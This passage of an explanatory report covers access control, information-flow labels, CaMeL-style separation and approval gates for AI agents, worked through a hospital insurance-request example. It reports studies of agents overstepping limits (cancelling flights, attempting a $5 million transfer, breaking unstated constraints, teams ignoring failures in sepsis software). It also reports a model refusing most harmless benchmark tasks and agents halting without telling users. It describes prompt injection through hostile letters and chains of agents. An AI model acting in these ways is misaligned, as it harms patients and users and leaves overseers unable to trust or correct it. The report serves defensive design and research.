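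In their November survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that least privilege should begin even earlier, when the agent chooses its plan. They compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all its permissions even though the task can be done without the extra ones, so trimming the permissions of a fixed plan would never reveal the excess.

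Zhou and Zhang propose looking for a plan π that would do the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set already granted. The hospital's assistant could satisfy this by calling a tool that returns three physiotherapy fields instead of fetching the file and searching it. Sometimes one plan might read very sensitive data inside the hospital while another sends less sensitive data outside, and Zhou and Zhang accept that neither is better under every policy.

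### What the assistant keeps and what it sends

Suppose the assistant saves a note that Ms A finished physiotherapy in October and was still in pain. The following week, a clerk from another clinic asks about her. If the note is in a memory that all users share, the assistant can repeat it without opening the physiotherapy record, so the permission filter never runs. Each note therefore needs a list of permitted readers, a statement of why the assistant saved it and an expiry date. The software also has to filter searches of the memory as strictly as searches of the records.

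As Zhou and Zhang point out, a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source, so the hospital needs separate controls on stored information. Nothing can recall what a recipient already has. A hostile instruction that the assistant copies from a letter into its notes may also later look like the hospital's own information, so Surapani and colleagues want such notes to keep an untrusted label. For routine insurance requests, it is probably simpler to delete the assistant's notes when the task ends and keep the finished request in the patient's file, where the normal access rules apply.

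Permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a report crosses several boundaries, including those to an outside processing service, a second agent that reviews the draft and the final recipient, and each crossing needs its own permission. If the hospital rents its language model from an outside company, anything entered into the model is disclosed to that company before the insurer receives anything.

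A coarse credential can also fail to enforce a restriction that the system recorded correctly. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the credential allows sending mail in general, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. An update can also make a tool start forwarding data to an outside service without changing the tool's name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang suggest a written contract for each tool, listing what it may read, send and change, which the enforcement software would compare with the user's permission. A contract that omits an effect would make the tool seem safer than it is.

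### Harmless records that add up

Suppose the clerk may see Ms A's appointment times but not the addiction clinic's records. All staff may see the hospital's room timetable. The clerk asks why Ms A is never free on Thursday mornings. The permission filter allows the assistant to look up both her Thursday appointment and the room timetable. The assistant finds that the addiction clinic uses her appointment room at that hour, and answers the question.

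Even if the clerk is allowed to read each source the assistant uses, the clerk may not be entitled to the combined answer. Whoever opened the timetable to all staff was deciding about rooms and had no reason to think about diagnoses. The combined answer is new information, so the hospital has to decide separately whether this clerk may learn that Ms A attends the addiction clinic, and it should not allow it. A determined clerk could have worked it out by hand, but an assistant can do it in seconds for someone who had no intention of prying.

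Totals can also reveal sensitive data about one person. If an assistant reports that 12 of a doctor's patients attend the addiction clinic, and then that 11 do when it leaves out Ms A, the reader can work out that she attends.

Nobody can list every inference in advance, but limiting each task to the data it needs helps a good deal. A task that prepares scan requests, for example, does not need the room timetable. The hospital can also refuse to give totals for small groups, although that alone would not stop somebody from subtracting one large group's total from another's to work out a small group's total. A system can keep a history of what it has disclosed across tasks, as one of the designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey does. A reviewing model could check whether a finished answer reveals a restricted topic, but it will miss some disclosures.

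### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Some combinations of access are dangerous whatever the individual records contain. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have: it can process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs all three, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, access the data and send it out. The paper recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It recommends supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that needs all three.

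The hospital's assistant has all three: it reads documents from outside the hospital, uses private data and can send information out. It needs the private data to do its job, and a letter from an outside physiotherapist may be exactly the evidence it needs. The remaining option is to restrict what it sends. Meta accepts a design in which the agent can write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the message. A tool that submits forms only to the insurer on file would meet this condition and block theft by a stranger. However, a hostile letter could still cause the assistant to send the insurer far more than it should, so the field list remains necessary.

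An agent's access can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet with no private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Surapani and colleagues propose a related rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted content needs new authorisation before it writes anything.

The Rule of Two's main strength is probably that it is easy to apply in a design meeting. It covers only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says that users may blindly approve warnings and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The gym agent, for example, took a stranger off a waiting list with no hostile text involved.

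### Several agents, each within its limits

A hospital could apply the Rule of Two to each agent and still violate it across the whole system. Suppose one agent reads incoming letters, another reads patient records, and a third sends messages. If they pass text to one another, instructions in a malicious letter could cause patient records to be sent outside the hospital, even though each agent looks safe on its own.

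*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to look for such chains before the agents start running. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two can message each other directly. It keeps the arrow only if the pair's permissions lie far enough apart in the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, is permitted to do.

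Parisel measures how far apart two resources are by drawing the organisation as a tree and calculating d = F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. In the worked example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If the smallest shared unit is the whole company, the distance with the same factor is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875.

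A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective permissions span more than a set distance, somebody has approved every arrow, and the arrows do not link agents in ways that defeat a control. In one case from the example, one agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads when deciding on it. Each agent stays within its individual limit, but the method flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision about its own request.

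The theory treats any possible influence over another agent as full use of that agent's permissions, so it will raise false alarms. It can also miss problems because distance depends on the organisation chart. A letter-reading agent and a sending agent in the same orthopaedic clinic might fall below the threshold, which would remove the arrow between them. Lowering the threshold would restore that arrow, along with many others. The model also gives reading a file and deleting it a distance of zero, because both concern the same resource. Parisel does not test the method on a working system, so the method is best used to prompt a review.

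### Labels that travel with the data

Filters and field lists control what data goes into the model, while labels are meant to control what happens to it afterwards. A label is a tag that software attaches to a piece of data and copies to anything made from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. Its confidentiality label for an item x can be R(x), the set of people who may read x. When the system combines x with another item y, the result gets the label R(x) ∩ R(y), so only people who may read both items can read the result. Suppose the clerk, the doctor and the insurer may all read the knee findings, but only the doctor may read the psychiatrist's letter. Only the doctor may then read a summary that draws on both, and the sending tool will not send it to the insurer. Another label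 records whether the data came from a trusted source, so the software can block a consequential action that untrusted text could have influenced.

These labels track the sources of data and ignore its meaning. In the addiction clinic example, the clerk is allowed to read both the appointment and the timetable, so the clerk is in the intersection of the two sets and the label would let the answer through.

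Labels can also be too strict. Once a model has read the psychiatrist's letter, everything it writes afterwards inherits the letter's restriction, including sentences unrelated to it. *APPA* (2026) describes later steps as permanently stranded and presents a system for recovering from this. FIDES avoids some of the problem by storing a sensitive result under a variable name. The planning model sees only the name and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. If the planning model needs a fact from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. This limits how much information the answer can carry, but Zhou and Zhang observe that a single "yes" can release a confidential draft, so the software should also check that the source of the "yes" has the authority to approve the release.

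### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from data further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before the system fetches any records. A quarantined model reads the records and letters but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the data rules before every tool call.

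For Ms A, the program might fetch the X-ray report, extract the date and finding, fetch the three physiotherapy fields, fill in the form and send it to the insurer on file. A hostile letter cannot add a step that emails the file to a stranger, because the planning model never reads the letter. The letter could still corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts, such as a date or an address. The data rules are meant to catch some of these cases, for instance by blocking the sending of private data to an address that came from a letter.

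### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data rules and measured how the separation affected the share of tasks completed. They used 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and divided the tools for each area among several agents. They also built multi-CaMeL, an extension for agents that call other agents.

| Model | No protection | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
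|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, without refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because the test looks like a security exercise, so its row covers only the other 45. The two newer models lost much less than the older ones, which suggests that the loss from planning ahead is shrinking.

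The extension is needed because protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. One agent can paste text from a database into its instructions to another. The second agent's planning model then treats the text as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, prompt injections succeeded in an average of 12.9% of attempts with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

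Most of the failures occurred because the program could not respond to what it found. In some runs on a separate set of industrial tasks, an agent could not find the requested data and instead returned data for a similar machine or period. The fixed program then carried on. The equivalent for Ms A would be a request that cites physiotherapy for her shoulder.

These results leave out the part of CaMeL that restricts where data may go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with and without these restrictions on 16 banking tasks, running each three times with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without the restrictions and 18 with them. With the restrictions on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similarly low completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks and stopped all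 629 attacks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the same tasks.

This loss may be avoidable. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its rules always on. Before it sees any outside data, it can declare in its plan that a particular untrusted item is acceptable for a particular step. This permission can let attacks through. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed. The comparison is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and the comparison covers only 16 tasks. Costa and colleagues likewise found that hiding data in variables recovers some of the lost work. With rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1, both now old models.

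Tracking labels correctly is also difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leave a value marked public when secret data caused the program to skip the step that would have changed it. Anyone who sees the unchanged value can infer the secret. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's rules apply at individual moments and cannot naturally express a requirement about a whole run. For example, a hospital might want to require the assistant to eventually delete its working copy of the file.

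The approach fits least well when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The system that Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models in this setting, and it left out the data rules. A rule can govern a tool called "send email", but a click might send a message or close a window, depending on what is under the pointer.

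Prior authorization suits these designs better than most tasks do, because the steps, the recipient and the fields hardly change from one patient to the next. The hospital could have engineers write and test the program once, so no model has to plan it. Such a program handles surprises like Ms A's missing physiotherapy record badly, unless the engineers included a branch for them.

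## Deciding when an assistant should stop and ask

If the assistant can't find Ms A's physiotherapy record, it can send the request anyway, keep searching, or halt. Halting means taking no further action on a step until a person decides. Other steps can continue, so the assistant could attach the X-ray report while it waits for someone to find the treatment dates.

### Reasons to halt

An assistant may need to halt for quite different reasons, and ordinary software can detect only some of them.

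| Reason to halt | Example in Ms A's case | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The assistant has no physiotherapy record | A rule, if the hospital lists the record as required; otherwise the model |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Send the request" could mean either of two drafts | A rule that counts matching drafts; otherwise the model |
| Action outside scope | Marking the scan as urgent | A rule |
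| Irreversible effect | Withdrawing an earlier request that the insurer will not reinstate | A rule that lists such actions |
| Conflicting evidence | The order says left knee, but the doctor's note describes the right | A rule for database fields; the model for prose |
| Choice reserved for a professional | Deciding whether the pain worsened during treatment | A rule for reserved actions; the model for judgments hidden in wording |

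Fixed rules work when the trigger is a specific action or a field that software can read. For example, the enforcement point can hold every urgent request, every withdrawal and every knee MRI request with no physiotherapy record attached.

Everything else depends on the model detecting a problem. Software can compare "left" with "right" if both are database fields. But if the doctor wrote "now worse on the other side", the model has to interpret the sentence to find the conflict.

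Reserved choices are hard to enforce because an assistant can make one by writing a sentence, without any special tool call. The hospital can reserve the urgent flag for doctors. But the insurer also accepts patients whose pain got worse during treatment, and a model might write "symptoms worsened with physiotherapy" after reading an unclear note. Rules about tools would not catch this clinical judgment because the model makes it in the text of an ordinary draft.

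### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an action is wrong with probability q, and an error costs L. The expected cost of acting without asking is q × L. Asking costs c, which covers the person's time and the delay. If the person always gets it right, asking removes the risk of error, so it pays when

q × L > c.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's requests contain an error, an error costs the hospital L = $2,000 in rework and unpaid scans, and a question costs c = $5. Acting alone costs an average of 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 per request, so each question saves $35. The break-even probability is c/L = $5/$2,000, or 0.25%, and the assistant should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is lower than that.

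People make mistakes too, especially when they check one routine request after another. If the person is wrong with probability r, the condition for asking becomes (q − r) × L > c. With the same figures, asking is no longer worthwhile if the person is wrong 1.75% of the time or more.

The rule is a simple case of an approach from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which discusses systems where either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment if it was high.

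Horvitz derived the two cut-off points by giving each outcome a value, such as acting when the user wanted help or asking when the user did not, and choosing the option with the highest expected value at each probability. The cut-offs change with circumstances. For instance, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then act only at a higher probability.

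He also recommended "doing less", but doing it correctly, when the software is uncertain. If LookOut could not work out a meeting's exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. The hospital's assistant could likewise write the draft with the treatment dates left blank, and not send it.

*Value of Information* (2026) extends the calculation to a choice among several questions. For each one, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a positive net value. A question whose answer could not change the action has no value, however unsure the agent is. For example, if the insurer wants only the dates, the assistant need not ask which physiotherapist treated Ms A, even if it doesn't know.

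### Why the numbers are hard to get

The 2% in the example is an average over many requests, but the decision concerns a single request. Ms A's request is very likely to fail without the physiotherapy record, while a complete request prepared the same morning may have almost no risk of failing. The hospital can measure the average by checking past requests, but for a single case it would have to rely largely on the model's own confidence, which is often inaccurate. The mistake that makes an action wrong can also hide the risk, because a model that has mistaken one draft for another may not report any doubt.

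The size of L depends on whose losses count. When the gym agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, the stranger bore the loss, so a calculation that included only the user's losses would have favoured going ahead.

If a rare error could cost $2 million, the break-even probability falls to one in 400,000, and no hospital has enough past cases to tell whether its assistant meets that standard. For such actions, requiring a person's decision every time makes more sense than estimating q.

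The cost of a question, c, also varies. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists interruption, delay and lost trust as costs. The cost also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search for the missing fact, ask for it, or do work that does not need it. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

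Each failed search makes the next one less worthwhile. Suppose the records the assistant can read have a 50% chance of containing Ms A's treatment dates, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the dates if they are there. The first search then has a 25% chance of succeeding. After two failures, the third has only a 10% chance, because the dates are probably not in those records.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, since the person may answer while the agent does that work. They also proved that no policy based only on each task's own state is optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others in the queue. Their method, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced average cost by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules across 864 simulated cases. The model assumes that people's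 answers are always correct and that the chances of a successful search are known, so the reduction in a real office could be quite different.

### How agents behave when they should stop

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents halt at the right moments. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy document. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

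An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Stronger models have come out since, but better general ability may not be enough. Models that could complete a task were no more likely to stop correctly on the paired task. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping, while Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping.

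The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct, and worst when evidence conflicted, getting 28%. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the cases where the agent failed to stop on those tasks, a tool's output had already contained evidence of the problem.

Some agents acted before they found the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were also no more cautious when a task would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of information-only tasks.

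#### What prompts a question

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what makes an agent ask. They took 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the aim, how precisely they identified the object to change, and how much damage a mistake could do, while the simulated system and the correct action stayed the same. They tested five combinations of model and harness, all with permission to act without confirmation.

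Agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but not consistently more often as the aim became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked a question in 30.2% of runs with the clearest aim, 63.1% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 49.6% at the vaguest. The size of the possible harm made little difference. The agent asked in 42.0% of low-harm runs and 47.1% of high-harm runs. Across all five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5% of low-harm runs and 64.0% of high-harm runs.

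Ji and colleagues explain that when a request doesn't specify its object, the agent has something definite to ask. For example, it can see three old branches and ask which one the user means. A vague aim provides no such set of options, and a warning of danger doesn't identify a missing fact. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment measured behaviour and did not test the explanation directly.

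When the instruction gave only the vaguest description of the object, agents still acted in 59.5% of runs. Only 8.6% of those actions were correct and within bounds, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the object exactly. Across all instructions, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the combination. The models were mostly small, so these rates may overstate the problem for the best current agents.

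#### Missing constraints

Agents have a different problem with rules that nobody has told them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files. They ran seven versions of each task three times on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, 20,160 runs in total.

When Huang and colleagues gave agents full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and did so within the constraints in 76.5%. When the constraints were left out, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, but every completed run broke at least one constraint. When the goal was left out, agents completed the task in only 13.8% of runs, and some of those runs succeeded because the agents had stopped to ask.

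Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering agents' questions without actually answering them. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task under full instructions. Estimated success rose by 24.1 percentage points when goals were missing but only 3.2 points when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints.

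It is a bit harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule it had never seen, although an employee who found a file of passwords would probably check before opening it. An agent cannot ask about a rule it does not know exists, so a hospital should put its constraints in the enforcement point, where they apply even if a clerk forgets to mention them to the agent.

#### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

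Agents may fail to ask even when they can recognise a problem. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and the model that asked most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

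"Knowing" may be a slight overstatement. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a habit of saying "ambiguous". The models are also old now, dating from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. Once Ms A's file is in the input, an assistant may likewise treat the clerk's request as answerable because it has a lot of material. This finding is worth retesting on newer models because it bears on any assistant that uses retrieval.

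#### Asking too late

A question can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information from agents and supplied it at set points during the task. On one set of short tasks with a missing goal, agents had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts without the information. The chance was 78% if the information arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point.

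In a separate test, the agents decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and its first question came on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. So if the assistant is unsure which scan the clerk wants, it should ask before it searches the records. It can ask where to find the treatment dates a little later.

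### Getting agents to ask

One remedy is to give the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions. Without one, a model has to end its turn to ask, and the harness may treat that as a finished job. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. They suspect that an explicit asking tool explains the difference, although the harnesses also differ in other ways. Such a tool is not enough by itself, because Gemini 3 Flash had one in Gulati and colleagues' test and never used it.

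A second approach trains a model on the value of its questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent at work and decide after each tool call whether to put a question to the user. During training, the clarifier proposes several questions and a simulated user answers each one. Since the researchers know what the user really wants, they can calculate how much an exchange helps the model predict it:

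reward = (1/n) × [log P(goal | conversation + exchange) − log P(goal | conversation)]

P is the probability the model gives to the correct description of the goal, and n is the number of tokens in that description. A useful question earns a positive reward, silence earns zero, and a question that only distracts can earn a negative reward. The simulated user reveals information only when asked a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards by asking something vague every time.

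Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five different agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It raised the average success rate modestly, from 23.6% to 27.3%, and asked about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions and lowered the rate slightly, to 23.0%. The method needs training examples that record the user's true goal, and hospitals rarely have these.

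The third remedy is a rule that stops the assistant regardless of the model's assessment. Three models in Liu and colleagues' tests tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the payments failed only because the simulated account had too little money. A limit on transfers would have blocked the payments whether or not the models detected a problem. A rule can also set the order of steps, so that the booking tool cannot cancel a flight until the agent has found a replacement.

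Rules for when an assistant should stop and ask cover only the cases somebody thought to list, and they also stop some harmless actions. It seems best to use them for severe or irreversible effects and for required documents, and to rely on tools and training for ambiguity and conflicting evidence, which rules mostly can't detect.

### The price of needless questions

An agent that stops more readily will also stop when it shouldn't. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly on 79.0% of the tasks that called for stopping but handled only 76.5% of the other tasks correctly. Gemini 3 Flash stopped correctly on only 43.6% of the tasks that called for it but handled 91.7% of the others correctly. Some of the failures to act may have been ordinary mistakes, but the pattern across models suggests a real trade-off.

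Asking more questions does not always improve an agent's work. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, one agent's average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracts the agent.

If the assistant asks a $5 question about each of 1,000 requests and 2% contain an error, 980 of the questions are needless. Asking is still worthwhile under the ask-or-act rule, since $5,000 of questions prevents $40,000 of errors. Suppose a filter could pick out the 100 riskiest requests, and these contained 15 of the 20 errors. Asking about the other 900 would cost $4,500 and could prevent the remaining $10,000 of errors, so it would still be worth asking about all 1,000.

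That result depends on the clerk reading the nine-hundredth request as carefully as the first. If the clerk gets bored and catches only a quarter of the remaining errors, the extra questions cost $4,500 and save about $2,500. The hospital would then do better to ask only about the risky 100 and accept a few mistakes in the rest.

### What a good halt leaves behind

Stopping is useful only if someone can continue the work. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where agents should have stopped, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that it had stopped or why. If this happened in Ms A's case, the clerk might assume that the request had gone to the insurer and learn otherwise only when Ms A arrives for her scan.

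The assistant should record what it has done, what it needs to know, what the choices are and who should decide. For Ms A, the note might read:

> The request for Ms A's knee MRI is drafted but not sent. The X-ray report and doctor's note are attached. The assistant found no physiotherapy record, but it cannot open the physiotherapy system. The insurer needs proof of at least four weeks of treatment in the last six months, or of worsening during treatment. Mr B, the authorizations clerk, has until noon on Thursday to choose whether to (1) attach the record, (2) ask Ms A's doctor whether treatment took place elsewhere, or (3) hold the request until she has completed treatment. The request stays unsent until then.

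In the note, the assistant writes "no physiotherapy record found" rather than "the patient has had no physiotherapy" because it has not seen the system where the record would be. It also asks Mr B a question he can answer, since "Please advise on how to proceed" would leave him to rework the problem from the beginning.

The assistant should ask a named person, because a message to a shared inbox can wait for days while each reader assumes somebody else has dealt with it. The hospital also needs a deputy for when Mr B is away, and a safe default if neither replies. Here the default is to send nothing, but if a delay could harm the patient, the assistant should alert someone else well before the deadline. Once Mr B answers, the software should check the clerk's authority and the patient's details again, in case either has changed.

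### Problems that no agent takes up

Teams of agents can have the same problem as people sharing an inbox, where each may assume someone else will respond. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice.

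Teams of agents often put other goals ahead of patients' welfare. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team than for software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they discovered fewer failures. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage.

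Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and authorized to change any part of it. This raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. Appointing a safety lead without the document added 26 points, though less consistently across models.

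The evidence is weaker outside this task. When teams built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The experiments used only Claude models and scored the finished product, so they do not show how often a team would stop and ask a person.

The experiments still suggest a precaution for a hospital that splits its assistant into several agents. The agent that searches the records may report that it found no physiotherapy, the drafting agent may word the request to avoid mentioning the gap, and the sending agent may check only that the form is complete. One agent should be responsible for checking the whole request against the insurer's rule before it goes out. That agent also needs the power to stop the sending agent and ask Mr B, because reporting the problem to a manager agent helped little in the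 experiments.

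## Human approval and automated review of actions

After Mr B attaches the physiotherapy record, Ms A's request still needs approval before it can go ahead. An approval gate is a point where an action waits for a person or an automated reviewer to allow it. The gate holds the action even if the assistant has found no problem that would make it halt. Most of the actions a reviewer sees are therefore fine, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

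### Forms of approval

Under per-action approval, Mr B sees each tool call before it runs and allows or refuses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from LangChain that also lets a reviewer edit a call, and an Amazon service that can hand control back to a person to change the details. Editing would help if only one date in Ms A's request were wrong.

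Under per-plan approval, Mr B reads a list of steps before the work starts and makes one decision about all of them. He can see how the steps fit together, such as whether the assistant will check the treatment dates before it sends anything. But he cannot tell from the plan whether the assistant will later enter the wrong dates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later call.

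Per-session approval covers a class of actions for a set period. Mr B might allow the assistant to submit complete, non-urgent requests until noon. He then sees none of the individual requests, so the safety of the approval depends on its limits.

The last form is review afterwards, in which the assistant acts first and a person then checks the result and undoes any mistakes. This suits drafts and calendar entries. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and work out later what had happened. Undoing an action doesn't help once the insurer has read a record it should not have received. The hospital could instead hold each outgoing request for ten minutes so Mr B has time to cancel it.

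A hospital can combine these forms. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. Mr B would then approve the submission but not each search of the records.

If a person checks an agent's work only at the end of a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but checking every step may take longer than doing the job by hand. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their errors, checks at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. The experiment measured how quickly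 people got a task right, not whether they would notice a dangerous action.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people are asked to approve many actions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first approval of the day. If the assistant presents Ms A's request as complete, Mr B may look for reasons to agree.

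Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills they need to do it. They draw on what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation, which is that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. For example, if Mr B stops writing requests himself, he may get worse at spotting bad ones.

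Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent needs the person to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. Their worry is reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it doesn't establish how fast an agent's supervisor loses skill.

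### Anthropic's study of August 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of these prompts with an automated reviewer, a feature it calls auto mode.

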